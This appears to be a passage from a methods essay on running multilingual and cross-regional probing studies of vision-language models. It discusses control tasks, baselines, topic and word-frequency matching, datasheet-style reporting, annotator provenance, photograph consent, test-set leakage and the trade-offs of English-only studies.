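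The structure of the languages may also affect selectivity. A probe can memorise only the words that appear in its training sentences. IsiXhosa builds long words from many parts, so more of its test words will be new, which lowers the control score and raises selectivity regardless of what the model has learned. Igbo has the opposite effect because it has fewer word forms. This can't be the whole explanation, because Naija Pidgin also has few word forms and its selectivity was positive, but it is a good reason not to rank languages by selectivity.

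Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike real language: "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that replacing the trained model with a random one substantially lowered control scores. The control score therefore depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe. For name recognition, Aduah and Meyer used a second kind of baseline, training the same probes on randomly reset copies of the models. Using both kinds is safer than using only one.

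For an image probe, a researcher could assign random labels to kinds of objects rather than to words. If a probe for "one animal or several" does much better than a probe for random species labels, it isn't just memorising which species tend to appear in groups.

Behavioural probes need controls too. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) compares a model's answers when it sees the matching image, no image, a white image, random noise or an image that belongs to another item. Running these controls in each language would show whether a high score depends on the picture. A low score can have several causes, so Abtahi and Maksud first tested the parts of their task separately. Qwen3-VL-8B could tell who was acting in 99.0% of the pictures and in all the Japanese sentences in which the person acting was named first. Yet it judged only 63.3% of those sentences correctly when it had to compare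 them with the pictures. The model therefore either had trouble combining the sentence with the picture or favoured one answer.

### Matching topics and word frequency

Differences in topic between countries can distort accuracy, as well as searches for culture-sensitive neurons. The simplest solution is to choose the same number of pictures per topic in each country. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) uses a stricter method for text. It builds datasets in which every sentence has the same value of a property, such as the past tense, so that property can't help a model with the task. A researcher could similarly use only indoor photographs from every region.

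Word frequency is harder to match. A common English word may have a rare translation, and a model may fail on the translation just because it seldom appeared in the training data. Researchers can use a large text collection such as FineWeb2 to choose words of similar frequency in each language. However, one of the main reasons models do worse in lower-resource languages is that they have less training text, so matching on frequency removes part of the effect that many researchers want to measure. Results without matching show how well the model handles Swahili as people use it, while results with matching show whether Swahili is still harder when the words are equally common.

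### What to report

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document about how it was made, like the datasheets that accompany electronic components. Several of its questions matter especially for probing across languages and places. One is whether a sample represents the larger collection it came from, including its geographic coverage, and how this was checked. Others are who collected the data and how much they were paid, and whether each piece of information was observed directly, reported by people or inferred.

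A study should state whether it determined image origin from location tags, photographers' statements or place names in captions, because these are different kinds of evidence. It should also report how many images have no known origin and, if possible, whether locals or visitors took the photographs.

Readers need to know the annotators' native languages, where they live, how many worked on each language and what they saw while writing, because these details can affect the interpretation. In *MultiInpaintCOCO*, for example, the Russian captions came from the German translations, not directly from the English originals. Abtahi and Maksud disclose that for half of their pictures, the two recorded sets of human judgements are identical and have the same annotator ID, so their records don't show that two people checked those pictures independently.

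Results should include the accuracy, number of items and margin of error for every combination of language and image origin. Miller also recommends giving the number of clusters, such as distinct photographs. If a study publishes the answers to individual items, others can regroup them, for instance by city instead of country.

Gebru and colleagues caution that a datasheet doesn't verify what a dataset contains. If the creators misidentified half the locations, even a well-written datasheet will repeat the mistake.

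### Cost, consent and test items in training data

Cost, the most common objection to testing more languages, is a weaker objection than it sounds for translated captions. The people who corrected the *MultiInpaintCOCO* captions reported spending 6 to 12 hours per language, or 96 hours for all 13 languages. These figures may be too low, because the researchers had told them that the work should take six hours. The figures also exclude time spent on recruitment and on checking the English originals. Even so, most research groups could afford to add a language to an existing test. Collecting new photographs in several countries is far more expensive, so it makes sense to reuse GeoDE or XM3600 where they fit the claim being tested.

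Consent is a more serious constraint. Photographs of kitchens, weddings and children reveal a lot about the people in them, and exact locations make those people easier to identify. Publishing only the country or region of each photograph can reduce this risk. Gebru and colleagues ask whether people knew about and agreed to the data collection, and whether they can withdraw their consent. If someone withdraws, the test set changes, so studies should state which version they used.

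Test items can also leak into training data. If a model has seen every group's items equally often, leakage raises all the scores and may change the gaps between groups very little. But Western photographs are more common on the web, so leakage may raise their scores most and look like a bias in what the model represents. A small set of new photographs from each region, taken after the model's training data was collected, would help to detect this. Keeping that set private helps keep it out of later training data but makes the results harder for others to check.

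### The case for English-only studies

Careful tests in a single language, such as English, can show that a model contains a mechanism. For example, if activation patching with English captions shows that a certain layer carries the number of dogs in a photograph, different results in Swahili can't overturn that finding. Claiming that the model uses the same mechanism in every language requires testing other languages too.

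An English-only study may also be the better use of a limited budget. If accuracy is 60%, a researcher with 1,500 labelled items can measure it to within about 2.5 points in one language, or to within about 10 points in each of 15 languages. The 15-language study would detect only large failures, and the researcher might not have the time or language skills to check 15 sets of labels.

The narrow claim has to appear in the abstract, though, where people will read it, and not just in a footnote like the one in the SVO-Probes paper. Specifying "in English captions of COCO photographs" adds only six words. The stronger objection to English-only work is that if every group makes the same reasonable choice, nobody collects the Swahili data, and the next researcher has the same reason to leave Swahili out.
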